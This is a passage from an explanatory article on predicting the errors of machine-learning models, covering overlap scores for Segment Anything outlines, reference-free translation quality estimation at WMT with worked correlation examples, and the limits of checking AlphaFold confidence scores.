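Segment Anything, a model from Meta, outlines the object at a point that the user clicks. The usual measure of an outline's quality is its overlap with the true outline, which *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) defines as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside either outline}}$$

If the true outline contains 1,000 pixels, the proposed one contains 1,100 and they share 900, the overlap is 900/1,200 = 0.75.

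Segment Anything outlines the object a user clicks on in an image. A click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so the model proposes several outlines, predicts how much each one overlaps with the correct outline, and ranks them by that prediction. Gollakota and colleagues describe it as a network with two outputs, one for the outlines and one that uses the network's internal features to predict their quality.

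Many earlier models that outline objects in images ranked the outlines by category score, but a model can give "dog" a high score and still outline the dog badly. *Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) added a small network that learns to predict, from the image features and the proposed outline, how much that outline overlaps with the correct one. The predicted overlap is then multiplied by the category score. An outline with a category score of 0.95 and a predicted overlap of 0.6 gets 0.57, so it ranks below one with a category score of 0.85 and a predicted overlap of 0.9, which gets 0.77. *iFAN* (2026) still uses this approach, with a one-layer overlap predictor.

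These predictors differ in the errors they are trained on. *Mask Scoring R-CNN* trains its predictor only on proposals whose bounding box overlaps the true object's box by more than 0.5, so the training data contains no complete misses. *iFAN* includes outlines that match no object and gives them a target of zero. A predictor trained without such examples may give a high score to a neat outline around something that isn't an object.

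Choosing between outlines requires only a good ranking, so successful selection isn't evidence that the predicted overlaps are calibrated. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on calibrated scores. It treats a setting such as Segment Anything's mask score as adjustable and uses labelled examples to build a set of candidate outlines. A user could ask for a 90% chance that at least one outline in the set has an overlap above 0.8. The guarantee holds on average for new images from the same source as the labelled ones. The user still has to pick a good outline from the set.

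### Judging translations without a reference

Quality estimation scores a translation using only the original text and the translation. This makes it useful for new text, which usually has no human reference translation. A typical estimator is a multilingual network trained on scores that people gave to past translations.

The main tests take place at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. According to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), WMT has run contests since 2006 in which academic and commercial systems translate the same texts. A related task tests automatic estimators against human judgements.

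The report on the 2025 evaluation task, which *Pearmut* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Linguistic Diversity is Challenging and References Still Help", so estimators that see only the original and the translation had not made reference translations redundant. Automatic scores had not replaced human judges in the main contest either. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released a ranking based on automatic scores but said that a human evaluation would replace it because human evaluation is more reliable.

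Estimators usually agree with people much better about whole systems than about single sentences. An example shows how averaging can cause this. Suppose the quality of a system's translations varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 15 points. The estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and those of the human ratings 10 points. If all these errors are independent, the correlation between estimates and ratings for single sentences is

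$$\frac{15^2}{\sqrt{15^2+20^2}\,\sqrt{15^2+10^2}} \approx 0.50$$

Now suppose several systems each translate 1,000 sentences, and their true average quality has a standard deviation of 3 points across systems. Averaging reduces the estimator's error to 20/√1,000 = 0.63 points and the human error to 0.32 points. The correlation between average estimates and average ratings is then about 0.97, although the estimator is no better at judging individual sentences.

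Some of the weak agreement on sentences also comes from the human ratings. In this example, even an estimator that predicted every sentence's true quality exactly would have a correlation of only 0.83 with those ratings.

Averaging helps less when the systems are close in quality. If the standard deviation of their true averages is only 0.5 points, the correlation falls to about 0.52. This may be one reason WMT described strong translation systems, along with judging single segments of text, as big challenges in the title of its 2019 report, which is cited in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026).

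Averaging also can't remove an error that affects all of a system's translations in the same direction. Kocmi and colleagues warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use quality estimation to choose among their own candidate translations. Suppose a system writes eight candidates for each sentence, and their true quality and the estimator's errors vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate raises the average estimate by about 10 points but the true quality by only about 5. A system that would otherwise average 74 would then have a true average of 79 but an estimated average of 84, and would wrongly rank above a system that averages 80 without such selection.

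Even a weak estimator can reduce human work. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* concerns prediction-powered evaluation, which averages automatic scores over all the sentences, then adjusts the result by the average gap between human and automatic scores on the smaller set of sentences that people rated. With many automatic scores and the best weighting, an estimator whose correlation with human ratings is 0.50 reduces the number of ratings needed by 0.50², or a quarter, so 750 ratings would be enough instead of 1,000.

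### Conditions that favour error prediction

Proteins, outlines and translations have several advantages over the photographs in the classifier experiments.

| Task | Measure of error | Scored parts | Built-in estimate of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | LDDT, 0 to 100 | Every residue or atom | None in the coordinates |
| Outlining objects | Overlap, 0 to 1 | Several outlines per image | None for the whole outline |
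| Translation | Human quality score | Every sentence | Probability of the wording |
| Classifying photographs | Right or wrong | One answer per image | Probability of the category |

An error predictor can learn from nearly every example if accuracy is measured on a graded scale. A well-trained classifier makes few errors to learn from, but even a good predicted protein structure is usually slightly wrong. The difference between a residue with an LDDT of 60 and one with an LDDT of 90 is informative, even though someone might call both right.

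Scoring many parts of each input also produces more data. The test by Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues had about 270 residues per protein chain. Residues in the same chain tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than independent examples would. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 2.76 million residues give about as much information about average accuracy as 34,000 independent ones. That is still a lot, mainly because the residues come from 10,215 chains. The tissue dataset described earlier had 455,954 images, but they came from only five hospitals.

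A trained error predictor has little chance of beating a well-calibrated model's own probability estimate, but this limit doesn't apply when the model provides no such estimate. A translation model does assign a probability to its wording, but a sentence can have many good translations that share the probability, so a low probability may mean only that other good translations exist. An error predictor in these fields can be useful without being very accurate, since the alternative is often no estimate at all.

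### Why success in use is a limited test

People can check AlphaFold's scores only on proteins whose structures someone has determined, and these proteins are not typical. In the sample that Terwilliger and colleagues used, 86% of residues scored above 90 and only 2% below 70. Across human proteins, 36% of residues score above 90 and 42% below 70. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* adds that crystal structures dominate the training data, which sometimes leads AlphaFold to predict too much rigidity. Testing on more crystal structures might not reveal that error.

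The test proteins can also resemble the training proteins. Abramson and colleagues checked AlphaFold 3's calibration on newly released structures without removing those with close relatives in the training data. This is a fair test for users whose proteins have such relatives, but the scores may work less well on unfamiliar proteins. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, however, describes proteins that AlphaFold gets wrong because their relatives in the training data fold differently.

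Everyday use of the other systems provides even less evidence about how well their error predictors work. Someone who gets a bad outline can see the problem and click again, so a wrong overlap score does little harm and may go unnoticed. A fluent mistranslation with a high score may also go unnoticed, because people who need a translation often can't read the original. Developers are also more likely to release error predictors that did well in their tests, so the ones in use are a favourable sample.

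A stronger test would take a random sample of predictions with a given score and check every prediction in the sample. For translations, that means paying people to rate them. For proteins, it means determining the structures of proteins that nobody had planned to study, some of which may never form a crystal.
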